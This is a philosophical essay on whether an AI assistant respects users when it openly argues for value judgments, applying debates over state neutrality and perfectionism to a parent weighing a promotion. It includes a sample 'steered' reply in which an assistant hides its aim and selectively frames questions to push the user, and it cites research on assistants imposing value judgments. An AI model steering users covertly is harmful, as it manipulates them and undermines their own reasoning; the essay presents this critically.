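# Respecting users by giving reasons: may an AI assistant argue openly for its value judgments?

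## Neutral, argued and steered answers to a question of value

People ask AI assistants how to live, and the companies that build these assistants have to decide whether an assistant should answer with its own judgment. Political philosophers have debated a similar choice for governments since the 1970s. Many liberal philosophers hold that a state respects its citizens only if it stays neutral between their views of the good life. Joseph Raz, Joseph Chan and Steven Wall disagree. They hold that respect rules out coercing and manipulating people, but that a government may still favour better ways of living by other means. If they are right, an assistant might openly tell a user what she should do and why, and respect her as fully as an assistant that gives no verdict.

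Suppose a woman's employer offers her a promotion. She loves her work, and the new job pays more and comes with real authority. It would also mean travelling most weeks for three years, so she would hardly see her children, who are two and four. Their father is happy to look after them, and the family manages on what it earns now. She tells an AI assistant all this and asks whether she should take the job.

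In a neutral reply, the assistant surveys the considerations and stops there:

> People weigh a choice like this differently. The job would bring more money, more authority and probably better posts later on. You would also miss most of three years with your children while they are small, and a lot would be left to their father. You could ask the company whether it would cut the travel or delay the start. You might also think about which you would regret losing more, the job or the time at home. It is up to you to judge how much each of these counts.

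In an argued reply, the assistant takes a position and shows its grounds:

> I think you should probably decline. Your children will be five and seven when the three years end, and you can't spend those years with them later, whereas someone with your record may well get another offer. You also said the family manages on what it earns now. The best case for accepting is that posts like this are rare, your work matters a great deal to you, and the children would be well cared for. If you expect to resent having refused, that could change my answer. I'm about 65% confident, and much of that comes from how highly I value being close to small children. You may value it differently.

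In a steered reply, the assistant aims at the same verdict and keeps the aim hidden:

> Congratulations, that is a real achievement! Here are a few things to think about before you answer them. How old will your youngest be when the three years are over? Who will she call for when she wakes at night? Parents who travel for work often talk about the birthdays they missed. And does your family actually need the extra money? You can take your time. It is entirely your decision.

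The argued and steered replies push the user towards the same conclusion but differ in what she can see. In the argued reply she finds the verdict, the reasons, the best objection and the value judgment on which the verdict mostly depends, and she can reject any of them. The steered reply contains no false statement and ends by leaving the decision to her, much as the neutral reply does, so someone who saw only the steered reply might well take it for the neutral one. But the assistant has left out the father, the chance that no such job will come up again and the option of negotiating less travel, and it has picked questions whose likely answers all count against the job. Steering here means moving a user towards a conclusion without disclosing the aim. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and whether steering also counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

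A neutral assistant, by default, does not give its own judgment on disputed questions of value. A reason-giving assistant states its judgment openly, with its reasons and the arguments against it.

Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 6% of those someone wanted to know what to do in their own life, often in the form "Should I…?". Work and career accounted for 26% of these requests, and parenting was a separate category. The share may be higher for ChatGPT, where an internal OpenAI document puts life advice at 15% of conversations, according to Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026). Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI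 Document Reveals* (2026) notes that an employee gave the document to the New York Times and that OpenAI has not published it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from two public collections and found that people increasingly treated language models as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. One of its opening examples is whether to take a career risk by quitting a job.

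### Why the promotion is a question about the good life

Philosophers use "the good life" for whatever makes a life worth leading for the person who leads it. Neutralists want the state to hold back on questions about the good life, such as which pursuits to take up, how much to give to work and whom to be close to, but not when one person injures another. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which many liberals accept in some form, allows a government to coerce people only to prevent clear and direct harm to others. If the woman planned to leave two small children alone in the house, almost nobody on either side of the dispute would call for neutrality, so the example includes a willing father. The children may still lose something, and that loss is a fair reason to put to her, but missing a parent who phones from a hotel is far from the kind of injury the harm principle covers.

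This question also isn't party-political, unlike most of what AI researchers study under the name of neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), for instance, compares how far liberals and conservatives approve of the same answers from AI models, and reports that every model tested except Grok leaned liberal by default. Liberals and conservatives don't divide in that way over taking a promotion. The subject is somewhat political, since people argue in public about mothers who work long hours. But a father in the same position would face the same choice, and an assistant ought to give him the same answer.

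People disagree here about how to rank two values. Hardly anyone denies that close relationships and achievement at work are good. Franz Mang, a political philosopher who defends a moderate form of perfectionism, writes that human relationships contribute to the good life "of most, if not all, people". Yet two people can share both values and still disagree about whether three years of one is worth more than three years of the other. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, reports a parallel example from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, in which smokers and non-smokers may all value health and still differ over whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage.

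No one would object to some of the argued reply. If the woman had said that nothing mattered to her as much as these years with her children, the assistant could have advised her to decline by applying her own priorities. The reply becomes contested when the assistant judges for itself how much being close to small children matters, a question on which thoughtful people differ, and lets that judgment decide its advice.

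### Neutrality, perfectionism and rational agency

State neutrality is the principle that the state should not promote disputed views of the good life or justify its acts by them. Wall's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) sets out several versions. On one, the state may not promote the good at all, even without force, unless the people under its authority consent. Another allows promotion where society broadly agrees about what is good. On a third, officials may not justify what they do by appeal to a view of the good that reasonable people dispute. Under this version, a government could still promote one religion if it defended the policy as a way to keep the peace, which is a neutral aim. Some neutralists therefore add that the state may not pursue neutral aims by favouring one permissible way of life over another.

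Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, describes neutralism as a demand for a neutral framework of rules within which people pursue their own views of the good, whether or not those views are sound. Many neutralists grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some ways of living are better than others, but they deny that the state should act on the difference.

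Perfectionism is the opposing view. In ethics, perfectionists hold that some activities, relationships and achievements are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants them. In politics, they hold that the state may promote good ways of living even where people disagree about them. Mang asks whether the state should support art because art contributes to a good life, and whether it should discourage hard-drug addiction because addiction can do serious harm. Most liberal neutralists answer no to both questions, and most liberal perfectionists answer yes. The best-known liberal perfectionist is Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* appeared in 1986. As Wall (2022) explains in *The liberal state should not be neutral*, Raz could be both a liberal and a perfectionist because he counted a person's autonomy among the basic human goods.

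Both camps appeal to respect for persons as rational agents. The neutralist Charles Larmore describes a rational agent as a being "capable of thinking and acting on the basis of reasons". Such a being need not be clever or calm. The woman with the job offer exercises rational agency when she notices that her children will soon be at school, takes that as a reason to stay at home, weighs it against her love of the work, and changes her mind if she finds that she misjudged either. On Larmore's account, respecting someone means engaging this capacity.

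### From the state to an assistant

Coercion, the last of the basic terms, is the use of force or threats to control what someone does. In *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener divides it into physical coercion, such as locking a person up, and volitional coercion, such as the robber's "your money or your life". A threat is a proposal to make someone who does not comply worse off than they would normally be or morally ought to be. None of the three replies contains a threat, and the assistant will do nothing to the woman if she takes the job after reading the argued reply.

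Some writers use "coercion" more broadly. Kiener mentions researchers in El Paso who fixed mirrors inside supermarket trolleys so that shoppers would think about their weight, and a philosopher who argued that the shame this caused might count as coercive. In that broad sense, a question about who the little girl will call for at night might count too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses a narrower sense, closer to that of most philosophers, which excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. In this narrower sense, neither the argued nor the steered reply is coercive.

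One of the most demanding arguments for state neutrality is Gaus's, as set out by Mang. It starts from the premises that coercing someone without justification is wrong and that political power is always coercive, in small policies as well as in constitutions. Citizens are free and equal, and nobody is subject to anyone else's moral authority, so an official who coerces them owes them a justification that holds from their own point of view. But reasonable citizens rank values differently. Gaus concludes that officials can justify a law or policy only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it, and almost nothing that a perfectionist government might want to do passes that test. Even a subsidy for museums fails, because the state compels people to pay the taxes that fund it.

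This argument depends on coercion, and an assistant answering a question in a chat window cannot fine or imprison anyone. Taxes don't pay for its verdict, and a user who dislikes the verdict can argue back or close the window. Larmore's principle of respect is similarly limited by its wording. It requires that "coercive or political principles" be justifiable to the people who live under them, and advice about a job is neither coercive nor political. So an argument that assistants should be neutral must rest on respect alone, and it must show that a verdict on how someone should live can wrong her even when she asked for it and is free to ignore it.

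It might be possible to show that. The steered reply uses no force either, yet most people would still feel that it treats the woman badly, so it must be possible to fail to respect someone without coercing her. Part of the debate about the state already concerns measures that encourage people without directly forcing them, such as support for the arts, and some neutralists object to those measures too. Any part of their objection that does not depend on taxes or police might also apply to an assistant.

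AI researchers have mostly assumed that the case for state neutrality also applies to AI. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take their definition of neutrality from John Rawls, who was writing about the state, and extend the underlying principles to AI developers in a single sentence, without arguing for the step. Their moral reasons for neutrality do apply even where there is no coercion. They write that neutrality promotes people's autonomy to make decisions, acknowledges that values conflict and respects all viewpoints equally. But they are writing about political topics, and a defender of neutral assistants would have to show that a verdict on a promotion conflicts with at least one of those reasons.

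*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on personal questions. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not her own, or with actions out of line with her values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Each person, they hold, must discover her own values, and an assistant that substitutes its value judgments for hers risks disempowering her even if it means well. In the cases that worried them, the assistant did this by pronouncing someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribing what to do about the relationship, without turning the user back to what she valued. The argued reply is more tentative, and it points out where the woman may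 weigh things differently. Still, Sharma and colleagues also count it as a risk when users hand their value judgments over to an assistant, and the woman could do that by taking the argued reply's verdict and skipping its reasons.

An assistant also differs from a government in ways that do not all favour the same side. She asked for advice, whereas citizens rarely ask their government how to live, and she can get a second opinion from a friend or a rival product far more easily than she can change countries. But a few companies' models answer a very large number of people. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025. And while a government campaigns for a way of life in public, where its opponents can answer it, an assistant gives its verdicts one at a time in private, where nobody is there to notice if they all lean the same way.

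The question is whether the argued reply respects the user as well as the neutral one does, not which reply is more useful or which she would like better. She has asked the assistant for a judgment, so this leaves open whether an assistant should volunteer opinions to people who only wanted help with a cover letter. The question also assumes that the verdict is sound. Philosophers make the same assumption about the state, because a government that promotes a worthless way of life has gone wrong by the perfectionist's standards too. Bad advice to the user would likewise be open to criticism whether or not it was respectful. If the verdict is sound and the assistant gives its reasons openly, the remaining dispute is whether respect for her requires the assistant to address her capacity to weigh reasons or to avoid disfavouring the convictions she already holds.

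## Two meanings of respect for persons

Neutralists usually get from respect to state neutrality by an argument that Charles Larmore has defended in several versions since 1990. Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, begins with force. No state can do without it, so force cannot be wrong in itself. What is wrong, he thinks, is to seek obedience by force alone. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only because she fears a fine is still responding to a reason, as Larmore admits. But the officials who frighten her are using her ability to reason simply to make her comply, and they have not asked whether she could accept the rule as they do. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

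1. Persons are beings who can think and act on the basis of reasons.
2. To respect a person is to engage that capacity in her as we engage it in ourselves, and not merely to use it to get her to comply.
3. So the principles that a state enforces must be "as justifiable to that person as they are to us".
4. People who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about the good life.
5. A principle that rests on a disputed view of the good life is therefore not justifiable to everyone who has to live under it.
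6. So the state should set disputed views of the good life aside and justify its principles on common ground.

The quoted words come from Larmore's 1990 statement of the principle, which Wall discusses in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Larmore thinks people can disagree about the good life without having to doubt their own views. He thinks the disagreement persists because free discussion of such questions tends to multiply opinions: "the more we talk, the more we disagree". *Respect for Persons* (Larmore 2005) adds that people should back off from a belief only when they have positive reasons to doubt it. A neutral official may therefore be certain that her own view of the good life is correct. She leaves it out of the law because the citizens who reject it may be reasoning as well as she is. Larmore's principle mainly governs the choice of a constitution, and he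 allows that citizens may sometimes appeal to controversial ideals of the good when they vote on ordinary matters.

Several philosophers have rejected the inference from disagreement to neutrality. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, asks why disagreement should disqualify views of the good life but not liberal values. Larmore explains disagreement by people's different background beliefs, but people also reason about equal citizenship from different background beliefs. If disagreement among rational people disqualifies any idea, neutralists can't appeal to equality or personal autonomy either. To disqualify only ideas about the good life, they would have to show that fully rational people would agree about equality while still disagreeing about, say, the worth of art. Mang doubts that any philosopher of ordinary rationality could show this.

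Larmore's partial answer is that respect for persons is the reason citizens look for common ground in the first place, so its authority does not depend on their agreeing to it. He also has in mind an agreement among people who already accept equal respect. That protects equality, but the case for neutrality then rests on a moral claim that some people reject.

Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, objects later in Larmore's argument. He accepts that the terms of political life should, as far as possible, be justifiable to everyone, and he values this for the sake of friendship between citizens. But he also thinks the state may promote good lives. If these views are consistent, one can accept Larmore's third step and reject his conclusion.

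### Respecting a person and respecting her views

Wall's objection concerns what it means to respect someone who is wrong. Suppose a government campaigns for parents of small children to work shorter hours because it believes, correctly, that time with the children is worth more than most of what the extra hours would earn. It publishes its reasons and fines nobody. Some parents have thought hard about the matter and still put their work first. Has the government failed to respect them?

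A perfectionist can say that the campaign has treated people as rational agents, because they can change their present views of the good life and it gives them arguments for doing so. The central idea comes from a 1991 book by the political theorist William Galston, who held that when we judge someone's actions by a principle, we respect that person by explaining in full why we accept it, even if they cannot see the force of our reasons.

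In a footnote, Larmore accepts this as a genuine sense of respect, though different from his own. He writes that respect "really means a great many different things", and he wants only to identify the sense on which liberal politics should rest. Career advice lies outside politics, so his argument gives no reason to prefer his sense of respect to Galston's when an assistant answers a question like the one about the promotion.

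Martha Nussbaum, a neutralist, thinks the campaign might still wrong the parents who disagree. She grants that we owe respect to persons and not to their doctrines. But she argues that people's doctrines are so central to their search for meaning that a government which publicly denigrates a doctrine puts its followers at a disadvantage, "suggesting that they are less worthy than other citizens". On her view, this harms their standing among equals even if the government fines or imprisons no one.

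Wall turns these two responses into two definitions. Respect for rational powers, which he calls Respect (1), requires the state to respect its citizens' capacities to examine and revise their views of the good life, and to justify its support for sound views by giving citizens valid reasons. Respect for convictions, his Respect (2), requires the state to respect the views that citizens actually hold, sound or not. It covers only views that citizens reached by using their rational powers in an appropriately reasonable way and that are part of their sense of who they are.

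If citizens are owed only respect for their rational powers, the campaign for shorter hours is acceptable and respect does not support neutrality. Respect for convictions could support neutrality, but how strongly depends on the two conditions. The condition about identity limits that support. Suppose a surgeon works long hours because she cannot imagine being anything else, and a man in an insurance office works them because nobody there goes home before seven. Wall would call the surgeon's commitment identity-constituting and the office worker's peripheral, though he admits that the line is blurred. A policy that disfavoured only peripheral commitments would not violate respect for convictions.

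### How reasonable a conviction has to be

Wall puts more weight on the reasonableness condition, and he tests it with three possible standards. A view is fully reasonable if its holders would keep it as they learned more and reflected critically. Such people fit their beliefs to the evidence and stay alert for more. A moderately reasonable view need only survive the evidence its holders already have. They must be minimally consistent and adjust to new evidence they notice, but they need not look for it. The minimal standard, which Wall takes from Nussbaum, requires only that a view come from a person's efforts to find meaning or value in life.

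Three hypothetical mothers would each accept the promotion because they believe work should come first at this stage of life. Anna has talked to parents who travelled for work, read about how children cope with long absences, and kept her view. Beth has done no such research, but her priorities are consistent and she would listen to a good reason to change them. Carla looks to astrology for the meaning of her life, and she reads three years of professional triumph in her chart. Anna's view is fully reasonable, Beth's is moderately reasonable, and Carla's meets only the minimal standard.

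A state that respected only fully reasonable convictions would be free to disfavour Beth's and Carla's. Many people are more like Beth than like Anna, so this standard would protect few views and support little neutrality. The moderate standard also protects Beth's convictions, but it still allows the state to favour some disputed views over less reasonable ones, such as those based on astrology. Neutrality between nearly all views of the good life requires the minimal standard. But Carla's view depends very little on her capacity to respond to reasons, the capacity that was the ground for respecting persons. Wall suspects that no version of respect for convictions can both remain based on rational capacity and support neutrality as broad as neutralists have wanted.

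He claims only that a simple appeal to respect cannot establish neutrality, because philosophers dispute what respect requires, and that both sides can agree that respect matters in judging what a state does. He does not say which meaning of respect is better.

The tension is a bigger problem for neutralists in some disputes than in others. A neutralist could accept the moderate standard, give up neutrality about astrology, and still insist that the state stay out of the argument between people who put work first and people who put family first, because thoughtful people hold both positions. Wall's test weakens the claim that the state must be neutral about everything, but it doesn't show that a government, or an assistant, may take sides against Anna or Beth. To justify that, perfectionists have to show that someone can openly disagree with a reasonable conviction and still respect the person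 who holds it.

Nussbaum would reject the moderate standard anyway, and her reason concerns the word "reasonable". Rawls uses it mainly for people who are willing to seek fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, while Larmore uses it for people who exercise their powers of reason freely and openly. So it can describe how someone treats others, how well she thinks, or both. Nussbaum argues that once neutralists start judging how well people think, they can no longer sharply distinguish their account of respect from that of perfectionists such as Raz. She would therefore rather leave the quality of people's thinking out of the account.

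Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, replies that no adequate account of respect can leave out standards of good thinking, because if we respect people for their ability to respond to reasons, it has to matter whether they have done so. He concludes that Rawls and Larmore were right to include such standards, and that perfectionists can use them to give an appealing account of respect of their own. Nussbaum's defenders can fairly object that a government that graded its citizens' reasoning before deciding whose convictions deserved respect would be unpleasant to live under, and that Carla would have good cause to feel insulted by it. But that objection is about what we should let governments do, and it hardly shows that a friend who knows Carla well would disrespect her by telling her that the planets have no bearing on her career.

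### Convictions that make a person who she is

Neutralists have a stronger argument when they question whether a person can stand apart from her deepest convictions and inspect them. Raz and Wall point out that people can revise their views, so respecting the person need not mean respecting the view. But some convictions are part of how a person judges everything else. According to Larmore, Locke, Kant and Mill wanted people to treat any way of life as something they could reconsider, and the Romantics objected that some goods are open only to people who do not regard their attachment to them as a choice. Faith, a language or a place can be such a good. A believer who saw her religion as one option among several might no longer have what she valued. Larmore thinks reasonable people still disagree about which side is right, so a neutralist could say that perfectionists have already taken a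 side when they describe people as revisers of their own views.

Perfectionists don't need people to be that detached, though. Wall assumes only that those with mistaken views are not "rationally sealed off" from true ones, and experience mostly supports this. People join and leave churches, and some who never wanted children rearrange their lives after having one. They make these changes while relying on their other beliefs, often slowly, and someone else's argument may have prompted them.

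Tying respect to people's identities also creates a problem. A white supremacist may have built his whole life around his racism. If opposing a conviction central to his identity meant disrespecting him, a state that banned racial discrimination would disrespect him, and neutralists would have to say that he had forfeited his claim to respect. It seems better to say that he keeps the claim and that the state can honour it while opposing everything he stands for. Neutralists can use the reasonableness condition to exclude him, but then they have to decide how strict it should be, and Wall's three standards raise the same problems as before.

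A fair process is one way to honour such a claim. Members of a hiring committee who lose a vote don't usually think their colleagues have disrespected them, if they could make their case and the others answered it. A judge has to decide against one of the parties, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that courts still treat people with respect, because they hear and respond to both sides. If respect lies in the process, a state can act on one view of the good life without disrespecting those who hold another. But the committee and the court have to reach a decision, and a neutralist can reply that the state doesn't need to decide how anyone should live.

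*Politics, Truth, and Respect*, a chapter defending a form of liberalism that claims its principles are true, reaches a similar position with a different argument. It distinguishes ignoring a false view from ignoring the fact that somebody holds it. A state can reject a citizen's view and still take account of her holding it, for example by regarding her as a sincere inquirer who could be wrong. As a sincere inquirer, she also does not want anyone to accept a false view, even if it is her own.

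This seems right about argument, but people can also reject a view by sneering at it. Mang, himself a perfectionist, thinks it would be hard to deny that a state disrespects its citizens when it mocks their views, and complains that Raz seems to have overlooked this. So respect for persons is somewhat connected to respect for their beliefs, even if it does not require neutrality. A state may contradict a citizen's convictions, but it should not ridicule them or hold them against her.

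### Both meanings applied to the argued reply

After reading the argued reply, the woman can reject the weight the assistant gives to being close to small children and still use the rest of what it told her. If the verdict is sound, this reply meets the standard of respect for rational powers almost exactly. The steered reply does not, because the assistant has a verdict and never justifies it to her.

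Respect for convictions is harder to apply, because we don't know what her convictions are. She said that she loves her work and asked what to do. If she is undecided, she has no settled view about work and family for the assistant to disfavour. If her work is a large part of who she is, as it is for the surgeon, the assistant has advised her to act against something close to her identity. But it has not denigrated her work, since it grants that the work matters a great deal to her and treats this as the strongest reason against its advice.

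If the assistant had told her that no decent mother would consider the job, it would have belittled her and given her nothing to think about. Nussbaum's objection applies well to such a reply but poorly to the argued one. Nussbaum was describing a government that publicly denigrates a doctrine and so marks some citizens as less worthy than others. The argued reply is private and does not rank the woman below anyone.

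A neutralist account also supports the argued reply. In *Neutralism, Perfectionism and Respect for Persons*, Schefczyk (2012) holds that it is wrong to interfere with a person's autonomous choice even if the interference would certainly improve her life. He bases this on what he calls first-person authority, the right of each person to decide which of her own decent reasons to act on. A reason is decent, roughly, if it involves no obvious falsehood or fallacy. His main example, taken from the philosopher George Sher, resembles the promotion case. A man can marry the woman he loves only if he gives up an unpromising career. He has more reason to marry, but he has decent reasons for choosing the career, so nobody may threaten or trick him out of it.

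Yet Schefczyk does not think it disrespectful in itself to tell the man why he would be better off married. The man has the right to decide whether to listen and when he has heard enough. A close friend may press harder than a stranger, but even the friend has to stop when the man has heard enough. The woman with the job offer asked for a judgment, so the assistant has her permission to give one. If she writes back that she is taking the job and wants help with the acceptance letter, the assistant should help and not reopen the question.

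It is also doubtful that the respect that supports state neutrality applies to an assistant. In *Political Liberalism and Respect*, van Wietmarschen (2021) argues that political liberalism, the view of Rawls and Larmore, cannot rest on a moral principle of respect for persons, and instead defends a form of public reason as part of the civic respect that citizens owe one another. If this is correct, the duty to set disputed views aside holds between people who make laws together, not between a user and an assistant that gives career advice.

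The argued reply does worse under the fair-process view than under either of Wall's definitions. A good committee hears people before it decides, but the assistant gave its verdict after a single message. It did not ask what the work meant to her, or whether she had already tried to negotiate the travel. She can object afterwards, and the assistant told her what might change its mind, but it would have treated her more as a party to the decision if it had asked a question or two first.

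### When the assistant's judgment is mistaken

The argument so far assumes that the assistant's verdict is sound. Wall builds this assumption into his definition of respect for rational powers, which requires the state to support sound views with valid reasons. But an assistant cannot guarantee that its verdict is sound. It may overrate the value of three years with small children, or it may be wrong to think that either choice is better than the other. If it is honestly mistaken, and the woman would do better to take the job, has it still respected her?

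Some perfectionists seem committed to the view that giving someone a false reason, however sincerely, fails to respect her. Richard Arneson, as Mang reports him, holds that the capacity for reason aims at truth, so we respect it by appealing to true reasons. But suppose that two assistants consider the promotion with equal care, and one advises her to accept while the other advises her to decline. Both show their reasons and admit their doubts. At most one is right. It would be strange to conclude that only that one had respected her, when she could find no difference in how they had treated her. When a friend's honest advice turns out badly, we may wish she had kept quiet, but we don't usually accuse her of disrespect.

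Galston's version of the idea allows for error better, because it requires us to explain our reasons fully but does not require those reasons to be correct. Schefczyk also separates the complaint that an adviser is disrespectful from the complaint that the adviser may be wrong. He does so to show that well-judged interference can still be disrespectful, but the same distinction allows mistaken advice to be respectful. Wall, answering Jonathan Quong's charge that perfectionist policies deny citizens equal status, says that it is no insult to presume that a person's rational capacities are fallible. An assistant that presumes this about the user must presume it about itself too.

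Sincerity is not enough, because a sincere adviser can be careless. In the argued reply, the assistant tells the woman that someone with her record may well get another offer. Much depends on that claim, and the assistant may know almost nothing about her field. If it is guessing, it should say so. Otherwise she will weigh the guess as if it were information, and the assistant will have misused the capacity it was supposed to address. To apply to a fallible adviser, the definition should replace sound views and valid reasons with reasons that the assistant has good grounds to believe, stated with no more confidence than those grounds justify.

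The 65% figure in the argued reply is questionable by that test. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days when she gave a 65% chance of rain, but nobody can check in the same way how often closeness to small children turned out to matter more than a career. A percentage may be reasonable for the assistant's uncertainty about facts, such as the chance of another offer. For the value judgment, it would be more honest for the assistant to say in words how unsure it is and why.

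She can test the factual part by asking a recruiter or a colleague. She can test the value judgment against her own experience and what people she trusts would say. If she points out a mistake, respecting her rational powers requires the assistant to consider her reasons as well as give its own. Suppose she replies that her company fills a post like this about once in ten years. The assistant should then reconsider its advice to decline and tell her whether it has changed, rather than simply repeat it.

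## Raz, Chan and Wall on promoting the good without coercion

Governments that favour some ways of living usually promote them by funding museums, protecting forests and giving prizes to musicians, rather than by arguing with people. Raz, Chan and Wall defend policies like these with different arguments, and they don't share a single principle of respect. Wall reports in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that most perfectionists would let the state coerce people for their own good in some cases, though force is generally a clumsy way to improve a life.

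The three also differ over how much moral theory a perfectionist government needs. In *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang calls Raz a comprehensive perfectionist, because Raz bases his politics on a full ethical doctrine about autonomy. Chan is a moderate perfectionist who wants officials to govern without any such doctrine. Wall has defended comprehensive perfectionism.

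### Raz on autonomy

Raz values autonomy, by which he means partly making one's own life through choices over the years. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he says that this requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz illustrates the need for options with two invented cases. A man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has enough to eat and can decide when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a beast that hunts her, and she can never think about anything except staying alive. The man has only trivial choices, while any choice the woman makes could kill her. Neither is autonomous, although no other person has interfered with them. So a government that only leaves people alone may not have done enough for their autonomy.

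The options also have to be worth having. Raz thinks that autonomy matters because it lets people lead good lives, and that freely choosing a worthless pursuit does not make it good. Protecting bad options, he writes, "does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy". A government may therefore let a worthless pursuit die out, or make it more expensive, without reducing anyone's valuable autonomy, as long as enough good options remain. Raz thinks that there are many good lives rather than one best life, that nobody can combine them all, and that people need a variety to choose from.

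Individuals can't supply this variety alone. Raz's example is monogamous marriage, which two people can practise only in a society that recognises it. A career as a cellist likewise depends on teachers, concert halls and people who buy tickets. Raz warns that if the state refused on principle to support such things, it "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". The support he has in mind includes honours for artists, heavier taxes on hunting than on other pastimes, and grants for people who open community centres, which nobody is punished for not using.

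Coercion and manipulation differ from other ways of influencing people because they subject one person's will to another's. Coercion removes options, while manipulation may leave them all in place but distort how the person chooses among them. Raz thinks both can wrong someone even when they harm her very little, because people have come to read them as signs of contempt. This is his most direct statement about respect in the book, and it concerns how one person treats another. A government does not show contempt in this sense merely by holding that some lives are better than others.

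Raz allows some coercion in *The Morality of Freedom*, and his version of the harm principle also covers harm that people do to themselves. He would not imprison people for a pursuit that is worthless and harms nobody, partly because prison closes off nearly everything else they might do. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, an article in *The Review of Politics*, objects that his theory gives no principled reason against laws that enforce morals. That seems largely right. If autonomy has no value in a worthless pursuit, Raz can object to a ban only because of its side effects and the contempt it expresses, and a small, well-aimed fine would have few side effects. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong his premise that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good. If that objection is right, a person may lose something when the state closes off even a poor option.

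Neither criticism matters much for the woman with the job offer, because both her options are good. Raz's remarks about worthless pursuits don't justify pushing her away from either the promotion or staying at home.

### Chan's piecemeal judgments

Chan set out moderate perfectionism in *Legitimacy, Unanimity, and Perfectionism* (2000). As Mang reports it, Chan distinguishes two sorts of goods that a government may appeal to. Agency goods are virtues and dispositions that make up part of a good life, such as courage and practical wisdom. Prudential goods, such as friendship and the enjoyment of art, contribute to a good life. An official can say that friendship is good for people without comparing it with art or drawing on a religion or a theory of human nature, so the judgment is piecemeal. If she said that a life of prayer was better than a life in business, she would be ranking whole lives,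 which Chan wants governments to avoid.

Moderate perfectionists also allow the judgment that a way of life is impoverished because it contains very few goods of either sort. The philosopher Simon Caney gives the example of mind-numbing work, such as repeating the same task for long hours. The woman's new post would also have long hours, but the work is absorbing and carries authority, so Caney's judgment gives no reason to warn her against it.

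Mang attributes to Caney and Chan the view that a state can rely on piecemeal judgments without disrespecting anyone. In his 2014 book *Confucian Perfectionism*, Chan adds civility between citizens as a further reason for restraint. Civil citizens care about what they have in common even when they disagree, and they try to give reasons that others can share. A state that promoted a whole moral doctrine would easily damage this civility. Chan therefore restrains the state for the sake of relations between citizens, whereas Raz does so for the sake of each person's autonomy.

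Chan applies this to filial piety, the devotion to parents that Confucians prize. An official who urges citizens to honour their parents has to give reasons that would persuade people who are not Confucians, rather than appeal to Confucian teaching. In his 2014 *Review of Chan, Confucian Perfectionism*, Wall doubts that this will work. He argues that benevolence and righteousness get their content from the Confucian tradition and are too vague to guide policy without it. He adds that a comprehensive perfectionist can also value civility. Mang replies that citizens will never agree on a whole doctrine, however civil it is, but he shares some of Wall's doubt about the filial piety example. He points out that many people in the West value mutual respect and parental care without valuing filial piety as many Asians do.

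The vagueness of Chan's approach is a serious problem for anyone using it to advise the woman. She already knows that close relationships and achievement at work are good for people, but she needs help weighing one against the other. Mang says explicitly that moderate perfectionism promotes many goods without assuming that any is more valuable than the rest. An assistant that followed Chan and Mang could remind her of what each choice offers, but it could not use their theory to justify the argued reply, which depends on giving closeness to small children more weight than the job.

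### Who pays for the museum

Chan says that a state can practise perfectionism without coercion, and a museum that people may ignore seems to be an example. But people must pay the taxes that fund it, so Gaus objects even to subsidies, and the philosopher Thaddeus Metz makes the same point about taxes. Mang agrees with them and thinks Chan and Caney overlooked this. He therefore calls subsidies indirectly coercive and argues that the state can justify this kind of coercion.

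He asks readers to compare two policies and their effect on John, an adult for whom art really has no value. Under the first, John must attend art classes five times a week for three years or go to prison. Under the second, the state spends a small part of its tax revenue on museums and voluntary art classes, and John goes to prison only if he won't pay his taxes. The compulsory classes take up a good part of John's life, whereas the second policy leaves him to live as he likes and uses only a little of his money, out of taxes that the state already collects for purposes such as protecting basic rights.

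According to Mang, a government can justify indirect coercion if it meets two conditions. It must use the money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way, and each type of policy must matter a great deal to the public. He does not require every policy to benefit everyone. Students who plan to go on studying get no use from the job-interview workshops that their college fees pay for, but the same fees may support scholarships that help them. Similarly, a hermit gains nothing when the state promotes human relationships but may gain more than most people from its support for literature. Mang also thinks John should accept the museum partly because it is good for other people.

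This shows that a subsidy intrudes on people much less than a compulsory class does. Metz concedes that moderate perfectionism is substantially less coercive than the older kind. The reply is weaker against Gaus's demand for a conclusive reason, because a smaller tax bill does not provide one. Mang has to say that the welfare of others gives John such a reason even if John gains nothing. People who already think taxpayers owe each other this much will agree. But Gaus starts from the premise that citizens are not subject to anyone else's moral authority, and John could accept that premise and still refuse.

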